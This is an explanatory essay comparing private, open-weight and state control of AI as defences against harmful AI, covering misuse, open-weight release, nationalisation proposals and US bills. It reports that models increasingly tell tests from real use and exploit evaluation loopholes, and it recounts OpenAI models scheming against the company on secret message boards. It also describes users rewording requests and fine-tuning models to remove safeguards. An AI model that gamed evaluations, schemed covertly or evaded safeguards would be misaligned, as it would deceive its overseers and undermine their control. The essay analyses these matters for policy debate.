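# Would private developers, open-source releases or state-controlled systems counter harmful AI most effectively?

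## What counts as harmful AI, and who could counter it?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work. It answers questions, writes text and software, makes images and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer without supervision. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Much of the dispute over who should control AI comes from that difference.

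People disagree about who should control AI because the same abilities can be used for attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who wants to break in. AI may therefore be both a source of danger and one of the better tools against it. Some people want competing private companies to control it, some want anyone to be able to download it, and some want the state in charge.

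### Three kinds of harm

Most of the public argument concerns misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI model to do damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes criminals using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. It also describes criminal groups and state-associated hackers using AI in cyberattacks. Biological weapons are the gravest case. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. A safeguard here means any measure meant to stop a model being used for harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring users, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

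An AI system can also cause harm by acting against its operators' wishes. In mild cases, it fabricates an answer or writes faulty code. The extreme case is what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. They added that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

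Some governments also use AI against their own people, to watch them, censor them or break up opposition. This harm gets less attention in the safety literature. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, with no separate heading for state repression, though they note that systems which help a government analyse vast streams of data could also enable surveillance and social control. State repression matters a great deal to the question of who should hold defensive AI, because the government that would be expected to protect people is the one attacking them.

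A measure that reduces one of these harms can leave another untouched or make it worse. Locking the best models inside a government agency would hinder fraudsters and might delight a secret police. Open release, for its part, bears mainly on misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, left loss of control out of their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it more likely. (Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, and they say they will revise the list if evidence appears.)

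### Four defensive tasks

"Countering" harmful AI is really several jobs, and they call for different things.

One way to counter harmful AI is to deny attackers the dangerous capability. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or keep hazardous material out of its training data. Firms outside the AI industry can also deny attackers what they need. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

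Another way to counter harmful AI is to detect misuse as it happens. The company running the model, a bank, an email filter or a social media platform may catch it. This is difficult. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that searching software for flaws is ordinary work for a security engineer, so a company that sees the request still has to guess what the user intends.

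Defenders can also fix weaknesses before anyone attacks. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit one in 2025. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds TRACTOR, which aims to translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents a whole class of memory errors. Defenders can also take more routine measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

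Finally, someone has to respond once an attack has begun. Hospitals and utilities isolate infected machines and restore them from offline backups. In an outbreak, health authorities trace contacts and use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics. Bengio and colleagues list many such measures but say there is little evidence on how well most of them work against harms that involve AI.

Only denial and, to some extent, detection require control over the model. Repair and response require defenders to have capable models and the staff and money to use them. A policy that is very good at denial may therefore leave the people doing repairs with worse tools. How much this matters depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much protection a given amount of AI capability provides compared with the harm it can do. That balance may differ between computer networks and biological viruses.

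### What a company that hosts a model can do

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests through an app or from their own software. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can read it, filter it, slow the user down, close the account or withdraw the model. The developer can also fix a known flaw in the safeguards for all users at once.

These powers are real but have gaps. Users still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into steps that look innocent. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this can undo its safeguards. The weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced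 attackers. A thief would have everything a public release provides, and wouldn't be restrained by a company's need to protect its reputation.

Hosted models also have a political drawback, because the host alone decides what counts as acceptable use. A hospital or a small country that builds its defences on a hosted model depends on a company that can change the terms or cut off its access.

### What anyone can do with downloaded weights

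An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models open source, but weights don't let a user rebuild a model from scratch the way source code does for a program. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that a user can adjust the model by fine-tuning but cannot retrain it without the original data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) keeps the term open source for releases that include training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Such releases are a minority, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the description of its training data that the accepted definition of open source AI requires.

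Weights alone are still very useful to a defender. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals and check the developer's claims. A security team can adapt the model to its own systems and run it on its own machines, so confidential data stays in-house and no supplier can switch the model off during an incident.

The drawback of open release is that nobody can take the model back. A website can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but other copies remain and people can share them. The developer can't see what users do with the model or force an update on them, and users can train away its refusals. The developer therefore has to take any measures against misuse before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, cut hacking data before it published the weights of its model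 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The largest open-weight models are too big for most people to run on their own computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. Many users will rent it from a cloud company instead, and the company could monitor for abuse if it knew which model it was serving and chose to do so. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-funded attackers. They add that this barrier can fail, because a skilled team needs to remove the safeguards only once and can then publish the altered version for everyone else.

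### What a state can do

State control, in the broad sense, is any government power over who builds, holds or uses a model. At one extreme, the state owns the model, as some proposals for public ownership envisage. It can also fund models and defences, test a model before release, license the companies that train models, or forbid a release and punish anyone who goes ahead. Governments can compel people, which companies and people who download open models cannot, and they hold classified intelligence about attackers that private developers mostly lack.

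Many existing arrangements stop well short of compulsion. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed a European code of practice that commits them to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has awarded small grants for research on protecting society's systems against AI-related harm.

A state can inspect a data centre on its own territory or order a company there to block a user, but it cannot delete a file from a laptop in another country. If a model is hosted, an order to one company can cut off every user. If a model's weights are open, an order can prevent their release, but an order made after release mostly just removes copies from reputable sites. The US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla.

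### Mixtures

Few real cases are purely private, open-source or state-controlled. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released the weights, data and training code, making the model about as open as any that exists. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the US government and leading AI companies worked together on systems to secure critical software. OpenAI keeps its best models on its own servers, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two others as gpt-oss.

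A single model can be both a private product and an open release. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and has also given its weights away. Giving them away may serve the company's own interests. Three days after unveiling K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, and Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets the model spread on other people's machines.

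Developers can also change arrangements over time. Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This is the only possible order, because a company can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In their example, an open-weight language model could give accurate facts about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same facts were already on the public internet. To the extent that the model only repeats them, it adds little risk.

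This is the right comparison because restricting a model prevents only the harm that attackers could not cause without it. If an attacker can get roughly the same capability from another model or by another route, withholding this one barely slows the attacker, while researchers and defenders who would have used it go without. The same reasoning can equally count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from fake sexual images, because open image models let people with no skill make them of a particular person, which was much harder with earlier tools.

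Their method asks an analyst to name the threat and the attacker, establish how much of the harm already exists and what defences are in place, and only then look for evidence of added harm. The analyst should also ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven published misuse studies they assessed fell short of this standard. The dangers may still be real, but those six studies had not measured them. The answers also go out of date quickly, because both the models and the alternatives keep changing.

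Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss how small risks add up, a weakness that defenders of open release tend to overlook. Suppose ten developers in turn publish models, each slightly more useful to a poisoner than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added almost nothing, but together the ten releases help the poisoner a great deal. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation. Assessing marginal risk works for a single decision, but somebody has to keep track of the total. Marginal risk also doesn't determine how much added risk is worth accepting for the benefits of a release, as Kapoor and colleagues concede.

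### Who holds the strongest models

In late 2026 the strongest hosted models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a running ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Chinese developers made all of the top dozen entries. The gap between the best hosted and open-weight models is small. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers in October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights were public by early November. Anthropic and OpenAI have since pulled ahead again with Claude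 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind the hosted frontier at the start of December. The US government therefore has jurisdiction over the makers of the best hosted models, while the companies that publish the best open-weight models operate under Chinese law.

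## Why might many competing AI systems hold harmful ones in check?

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to publish its results and charge nothing for its patents. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the idea to the journalist Steven Levy in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015). Musk said that some people favour many AIs and others favour a few, and that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether having many AIs would also empower Dr. Evil.

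Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones. He thought that, in the same way, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of one AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a malicious person took control of it.

Altman was talking about two dangers, an ordinary criminal with a powerful tool and a single AI system so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. Spreading AI widely might prevent the second danger but still give many more criminals powerful tools.

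### Alexander's objection, and his change of mind

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, replied the same month in *Should AI Be Open?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a group of people in the 1920s who want to stop any one nation from monopolising the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but the bombs tend to explode while people are building them, and the world is in ruins within a week without anyone having to intend harm.

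Alexander thought the real contest was between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he loses if he publishes his work as he goes, so openness lets "the most careless person in the world" determine how fast AI is developed.

Alexander accepted that Altman could be right if AI improves slowly and does what people tell it. Many AIs of similar strength would then exist, and openness would stop anyone from exploiting a monopoly. He doubted that the world was like that. If AI went from the level of an animal to far beyond human in a month, other people's AIs would have no time to counter it. And if nobody could control such a system, it would hardly matter who owned it. He joked that even Dr. Evil having a superintelligent AI under control would be better than he expected.

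OpenAI's founders privately agreed with part of this. A correspondent sent Musk the essay at the start of January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should enjoy the benefits, but that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup", in an exchange that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued the company. So three weeks after the interview, the founders already expected openness to be temporary. Sharing the benefits is also a much weaker promise than Altman's, because people who don't hold the AI depend on its owner for protection.

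Alexander has since become neutral. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and other early critics had pictured AI as algorithms that, if leaked, would let anyone run a leading laboratory. Advanced AI turned out to need enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one. He puts the closed developers about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, which would give them that long to see a danger coming and prepare.

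Alexander also expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking that does some billions of dollars of damage. He thinks governments will then ban the models, because societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He would rather let that happen than spend political effort on a ban now, though he concedes that defenders of open weights may prove him wrong.

Alexander's two main arguments for comfort, that closed companies are ahead and that governments would step in, have both weakened. Raschka estimates the companies' lead at 93 days, about half of Alexander's figure. A ban after the first disaster would stop only later releases and leave the earlier ones in circulation. Neither argument is the one Altman made in 2015, that many equal AIs would restrain one another, and Alexander hardly relies on that one.

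### The July 2026 letter

Alexander was responding to NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter of 24 July that urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials were considering action against Chinese developers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed the letter and says Microsoft organised them.

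The signatories admit that altered versions of an open-weight model are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model and help make it safer. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied three days later that his company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he denied that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

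Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund start-ups that would like cheap models to build on. The signatories also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which lets a trailing developer catch up cheaply. Google and OpenAI's interests are less clear, because they sell access to closed models. They abstained at first and signed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

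Anthropic sells access to closed models too, and free competitors hurt that business. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its profits. Amodei conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He argued that such a ban would do little for safety, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The measures he does support, tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. These interests are a reason not to take either side's word on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, though they don't show that either side is wrong.

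The letter combines three claims that people have often treated as one since 2015: that rivalry prevents any single actor from dominating, that rivalry makes AI products safer, and that wide access equips defenders. These claims need to be assessed separately, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

### Does rivalry prevent one dominant actor?

Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about openness, agreed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power. Bostrom noted that computing power is fairly widespread and that money can buy it, so influence over AI would tend to follow existing wealth and power. Openness is therefore a much stronger check on a lone company with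 a secret breakthrough than on people who are already rich and powerful.

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, is most concerned about control over information. In a United Nations speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he predicted that AI assistants will stand between people and nearly everything they read. If a handful of American and Chinese companies supply all the assistants, he argued, those companies' biases will shape what everyone else learns, so people need a variety of AI systems for the same reason they need a varied press. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, so LeCun wants them to build one together and adapt it to their own needs.

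Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, also distrusts concentrated power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he criticized plans to save the world by giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained). But he thinks AI deserves more caution than other technologies, and he doubted that a balance among many rival AIs would last, because he had seen how hard it was to preserve such a balance within Ethereum. In a follow-up essay in January 2025 he suggested an emergency mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power for a year or two, though someone would have to operate it.

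Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes the claim most confidently. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. However, lawyers can balance each other because they argue before a judge, under rules that a state enforces, and a criminal who attacks a hospital has not agreed to any rules. Bostrom had raised this problem nine years earlier. Without a state strong enough to regulate competing AIs, he suggested, people might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever strong power looked likely to win.

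Zuckerberg also describes how the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and its owner could then outmatch everyone else combined. He hopes that several laboratories will reach this point at about the same time and devote most of their computing power to serving ordinary users, but publishing weights doesn't guarantee either outcome.

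Rivalry doesn't strictly require open weights, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete fiercely with hosted models. Open weights do add rivals, and they give users an alternative if the hosting companies behave alike. But a world with no dominant actor can still have plenty of fraud and sabotage, because extortionists only need power over their victims.

### Does rivalry make products safer?

In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that commercial pressure favors alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. People won't use an AI agent that works against them, he wrote, so any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind. Companies also face legal liability if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had delayed its model Muse by several months to work on safety and security, without first demanding that others do the same.

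Competition plausibly discourages faults that customers notice, since an assistant that deletes its owner's files will lose sales. It is less likely to prevent misuse, because then the customer causes the harm. A fraudster also wants an assistant that follows instructions, and the person who loses their savings never chose the product. Liability could give developers a reason to prevent misuse, but it depends on courts being able to connect the harm to a developer. That is harder when a stranger has altered a downloaded model, as the July letter concedes.

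Another argument for open-source AI is that outsiders can scrutinize it. The *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), submitted to the US Senate by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, compares open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people searching the code for flaws. This is true of some well-maintained software but only partly true of AI, because nobody can read a model's weights line by line to find a mistake, as a programmer can with source code. The statement also claims that recent advances had solved this "blackbox" problem, which was false then and still is. Outsiders can still find faults in an open-weight model by testing it, but people who have downloaded it may never install a correction.

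People inside the leading companies are less sure that competition improves safety. On 28 July 2026, four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Willison describes their worry as intense competitive pressure combined with AI speeding up AI research. According to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), Altman, Musk and Amodei called for pacing in September, but Zuckerberg did not. Altman and Musk, who had welcomed many AIs in 2015, now wanted developers to slow down.

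Bostrom had explained why a race might have this effect. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead could add it and still be ahead, but if its lead were only a month, a less careful competitor would overtake it during the delay. Zuckerberg's point about customers doesn't address this problem, because customers can't refuse a product over a danger that nobody has tested for yet.

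### Does wide access arm defenders?

The investor Marc Andreessen made an early version of this argument in an essay of June 2023. He accepted that AI makes crime easier and proposed using AI against it, for example to fight back against fake content, as Fortune (2023) reported. He wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers, and governments and companies to work together on the risks. He was also against letting large companies use fears about AI to win protection from competitors, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*

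Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can check weaker attackers because they have more computers to run them on. A bank can run thousands of copies of a model to look for intruders, while a small gang can afford only a few. He also wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. However, according to Fortune (2025), he had also said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model.

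Meta later stopped releasing its leading models openly for a time while, as Fortune (2026) put it, struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 it announced that it would publish the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and later those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg's basic argument is still that defenders will have more computing power and, in some cases, better models.

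LeCun sees less need for defence. In the speech that Belshaw transcribes, he called the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and weapon-making "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He said language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, and can invent new things only in coding and mathematics. The exception for coding is large, because finding and exploiting software flaws depends mostly on understanding code.

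### Five premises

For wide access to protect people, five things have to be true:

- Well-meaning users outnumber harmful ones.
- They have AI of comparable capability.
- They can turn it into protection as readily as others can turn it into harm.
- They do so in time.
- The AI obeys them.

Defenders' strength in one respect can make up for some weakness in another. For instance, if they are numerous and rich enough, they can succeed even when they work less efficiently than attackers. But even a large number of defenders can't help if the damage is done before they can act, or if their AI stops following instructions.

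Hardly anyone disputes that good actors outnumber bad ones, but David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute disputes how much this achieves. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026), he compares Zuckerberg's plan to handing all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. He points out that strategists spent careers trying to keep the Cold War stable with only two main players. Bostrom argues more generally that if destruction is easy and protection is hard, disaster becomes likelier with each additional person who can cause it. A majority is most useful when its members can share their work. For example, an engineer who fixes a widely used piece of software can protect everyone who installs the fix, whereas someone who is wary of a scam call doesn't protect their neighbours.

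The letter's signatories ask for comparable capability. Zuckerberg goes further and expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers. That is reassuring when a government is defending against a gang, but when a government attacks its own citizens, the attacker has more computing power. Amodei's chief fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or deep repression. He writes that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Releasing other models openly would not give the population anything comparable.

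Amodei mainly disagrees with the letter about turning AI into protection. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. For example, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about hacking, and wants limits on the physical production of harmful materials and faster approval of new treatments. Wroe doubts that an approach needing an exception for the most dangerous use is reliable for the rest. That goes a little too far, because software and viruses may differ, but Zuckerberg still can't rely on a general law that wide access favours defence. Buterin proposes choosing technologies that protect people and developing those faster, because on his view defenders gain an advantage only if people deliberately build it. He calls this approach "d/acc",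 for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

Timing is a problem even if defenders win in the end. Wroe warns of a period of "carnage" in cyber security and elsewhere before any balance arrives. Zuckerberg replies that widely available models are already helping defenders, and cites the company Hugging Face's use of them during a security incident. But he also proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets access. This defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before everyone else, would be unnecessary if simultaneous access were enough.

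The letter's signatories and Amodei also differ on when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to settle the question before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is riskier with an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall the weights once they are released.

In 2015, Alexander attacked the premise that AI obeys its users, and Bostrom developed the objection. Bostrom argued that having many AIs won't necessarily protect people from one that goes wrong, just as having many competing modern humans did little to protect the other human species then alive. If the systems are copies or slight modifications of one design, they may all have the same fault, and openness makes this more likely because it encourages developers to build on the same code. They might also fail together through unexpected interactions, as simple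 trading programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010.

Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt AI agents they don't trust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise their agents, developers will have solved alignment. But widespread use shows only that people trust the agents, and that trust may be mistaken. The newsletter Platformer objected that he had redefined safety as a question of who holds power, when it also depends on whether anyone can control the systems. It pointed to recent revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company on secret message boards for months before its staff noticed. Those staff had far better access to the models than an ordinary user has to a personal agent.

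## What is the case for state control, and who would check the state?

Many campaigners conclude from incidents like the one at OpenAI that AI companies should not judge their own safety. In a September letter to the leaders of the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They complained that under voluntary commitments, outsiders learn only what the companies choose to reveal.

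The case for state control is that governments have powers nobody else has. A government can make every developer on its territory follow the same rule and prosecute those that break it. That would help the careful developer in Bostrom's example, because the law could impose the same delay on that developer's domestic competitors. A government can also sign treaties with other governments, pay for protection that no customer would buy and punish people who leak secrets.

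People who favour state control disagree about how much they want. In the strongest form, a government would run the country's only advanced AI project. It could instead own some or all of the existing companies, decide which models they may release, or only test the models and report what it finds.

### A single government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be involved in building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thought the AI companies would work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and didn't expect soldiers to seize the laboratories.

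Aschenbrenner favoured state control partly because of the risk of theft. He thought no start-up could keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence, whereas a government could put the staff and computers behind military security. He also worried about who would be in command. Democracies put their armies under elected governments, and he expected superintelligence to be, at first, the most powerful weapon in existence. He thought leaving it with a chief executive would be like giving a businessman the nuclear arsenal.

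A single project might also be safer because fewer developers would have the chance to build a system that nobody can control. With no domestic competitor to overtake it, the project could also stop to fix a problem.

It is unclear whether a single project would slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives arguments on both sides. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might pull further ahead of China and have time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a large bureaucracy might slow the American project. Pausing would also be politically hard for a project meant to beat China, even with a comfortable lead. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain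 several companies without merging them.

Several governments could also agree to build AGI together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores in unfinished papers. Only states could sign such an agreement. Unlike a purely national project, a joint one would give the partner governments a reason to watch one another, but they would still have to worry about any rival that stayed outside.

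### Public ownership

US senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they would pay in shares held by a public fund. The government would get votes and equal representation on each company's board, and could use them to block decisions that hurt citizens.

Much of Sanders's argument is about money. He reasons that because the companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and code, everyone should share the profits, as Alaskans share the state's oil revenue. The idea also appeals to some people on the right. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes President Trump as saying in June that his economic views and Sanders's had "certain things that aren't that far apart". Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls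 Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks disagreed and called the proposal a "stupidity tax".

Owning shares in AI companies could make the government a worse regulator. If a new safety rule would halve the value of a company whose profits pay every citizen a yearly dividend, any politician who voted for the rule would be cutting voters' payments. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) raise this worry in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. They think the companies would accept the loss of stock, expecting to get more back in favourable policies. They would rather tax the companies' energy use and have governments develop public AI models.

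Full nationalisation would remove the private shareholders, but the government would still have an interest in revenue. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for it if investors abandon the two companies. They think the models could then serve democratic values instead of profit. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) also favours going beyond the half the senator proposes, and argues that executives who predict mass job losses have little basis for calling partial nationalisation unfair.

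The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He cites a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is a stretch because a company below the threshold would still have to obey other laws. AI safety advocates also disliked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already is. Anthropic then promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

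Ackerman also points out that the public can't see inside the laboratories, so nobody outside can tell whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors. This is a good argument for inspection but a weaker one for ownership, because a government can give inspectors the right to enter a company without buying it.

### Approval before release

Under an approval system, companies stay private but need the government's permission to release a model. Approval suits open weights particularly well because the government can't recall them after release.

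Members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because it would require approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

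Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them, because a system can escape control inside a laboratory long before its release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

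The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, officials could forbid fully automated AI research. AI company employees had asked the government in July to support this kind of pacing, which no single company can impose on its competitors.

The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, present it as ordinary regulation. Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that no other industry polices itself. The bill would give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues note that this power would apply almost immediately but that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models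 will match today's best hosted models long before those measures start if Raschka's estimate of the gap between them holds.

Other proposals focus on emergencies or on banning a single technology. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order would work only on hosted models. In September, Senator Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

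All of these bills are American. The US government can license Anthropic, but it can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights without an agreement with China's government.

### Government testing

If a government only tests a model, the developer still decides whether to release it. Government testers with access to classified intelligence can check for dangers that a company's staff may not be allowed to know about. Banks and hospitals could also use the results to decide what to prepare for, whoever releases the model.

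Senator Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. If monitoring is voluntary, the least careful developer, which most needs outside scrutiny, can decline it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing can be only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, allows. If CAISI has too few staff to examine every new frontier model, the government must either delay releases or let models through with a superficial check.

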